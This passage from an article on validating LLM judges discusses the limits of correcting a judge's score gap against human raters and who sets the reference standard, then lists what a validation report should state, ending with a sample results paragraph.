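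The objection is strongest when people give nearly everything the top score. On SummEval's fluency ratings, correcting Gemini-Flash's gap of 1.65 points would turn a 3 into 4.65 and a 4 into 5.65, which is above the maximum of 5. Capping the corrected scores at 5 would leave their average close to the experts', but the judge's 4s and 5s would become identical, so the scores would no longer separate good sentences from excellent ones. Keeping the original scores alongside the corrected ones preserves that distinction.

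Whether the objection matters depends on who has the authority to set the standard. A university's examiners decide what a first-class essay is, so a judge that marks for the university should match them even if they are generous. Five crowdworkers have no such authority over the quality of a news summary, so correcting a judge towards their ratings could make its scores less meaningful. Maia Polo and colleagues make a related point about Bridge, which can use any reference, from one person's ratings to a panel's consensus. Choosing the reference is a decision about values or purpose that can't be settled statistically.

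Checking facts can settle some disagreements. The Polish examiners could point to false citations that GPT-4o had missed, so their lower marks were better justified. A team can run a similar test by giving experts the items where the human and model scores differ most, hiding which score came from the model, and asking which score the rubric supports. If the experts often choose the model's score, the human scores need correcting first.

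### What a validation report should state

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that frameworks for automated scoring treat the machine as one more rater, whose agreement, severity and fairness its users must demonstrate. A report on an LLM judge should therefore state:

- the exact model version, the dates of scoring, the full prompt and rubric, and how the software turned the model's output into a score
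- how the researchers chose the items, and how many source texts and systems they came from
- who the human raters were, how many rated each item, whether they had practised with the rubric, and how reliable their ratings were
- the correlation for each dimension, with its confidence interval and the way the researchers grouped the scores
- the average and standard deviation of the model's scores and of the human scores, and the signed gap with its interval
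- the shares of items that the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails, if the scores will face a pass mark
- whether the gap differs between groups of writers or between systems, including any system related to the judge
- the method of correction, the number of anchors, and the error on items that played no part in fitting it
- when someone will next check the judge for a change in severity

The main results take only a few lines. For the example of the 1,000 outputs, they might read:

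> Three trained editors scored 100 randomly chosen summaries for clarity from 1 to 5. The model's scores correlated at 0.65 with the editors' averages (95% interval 0.52 to 0.75). The model's scores averaged 3.5 and the editors' 4.1, a gap of −0.6 (−0.76 to −0.44). After correction, the estimated average for the system is 4.0 (3.83 to 4.17).
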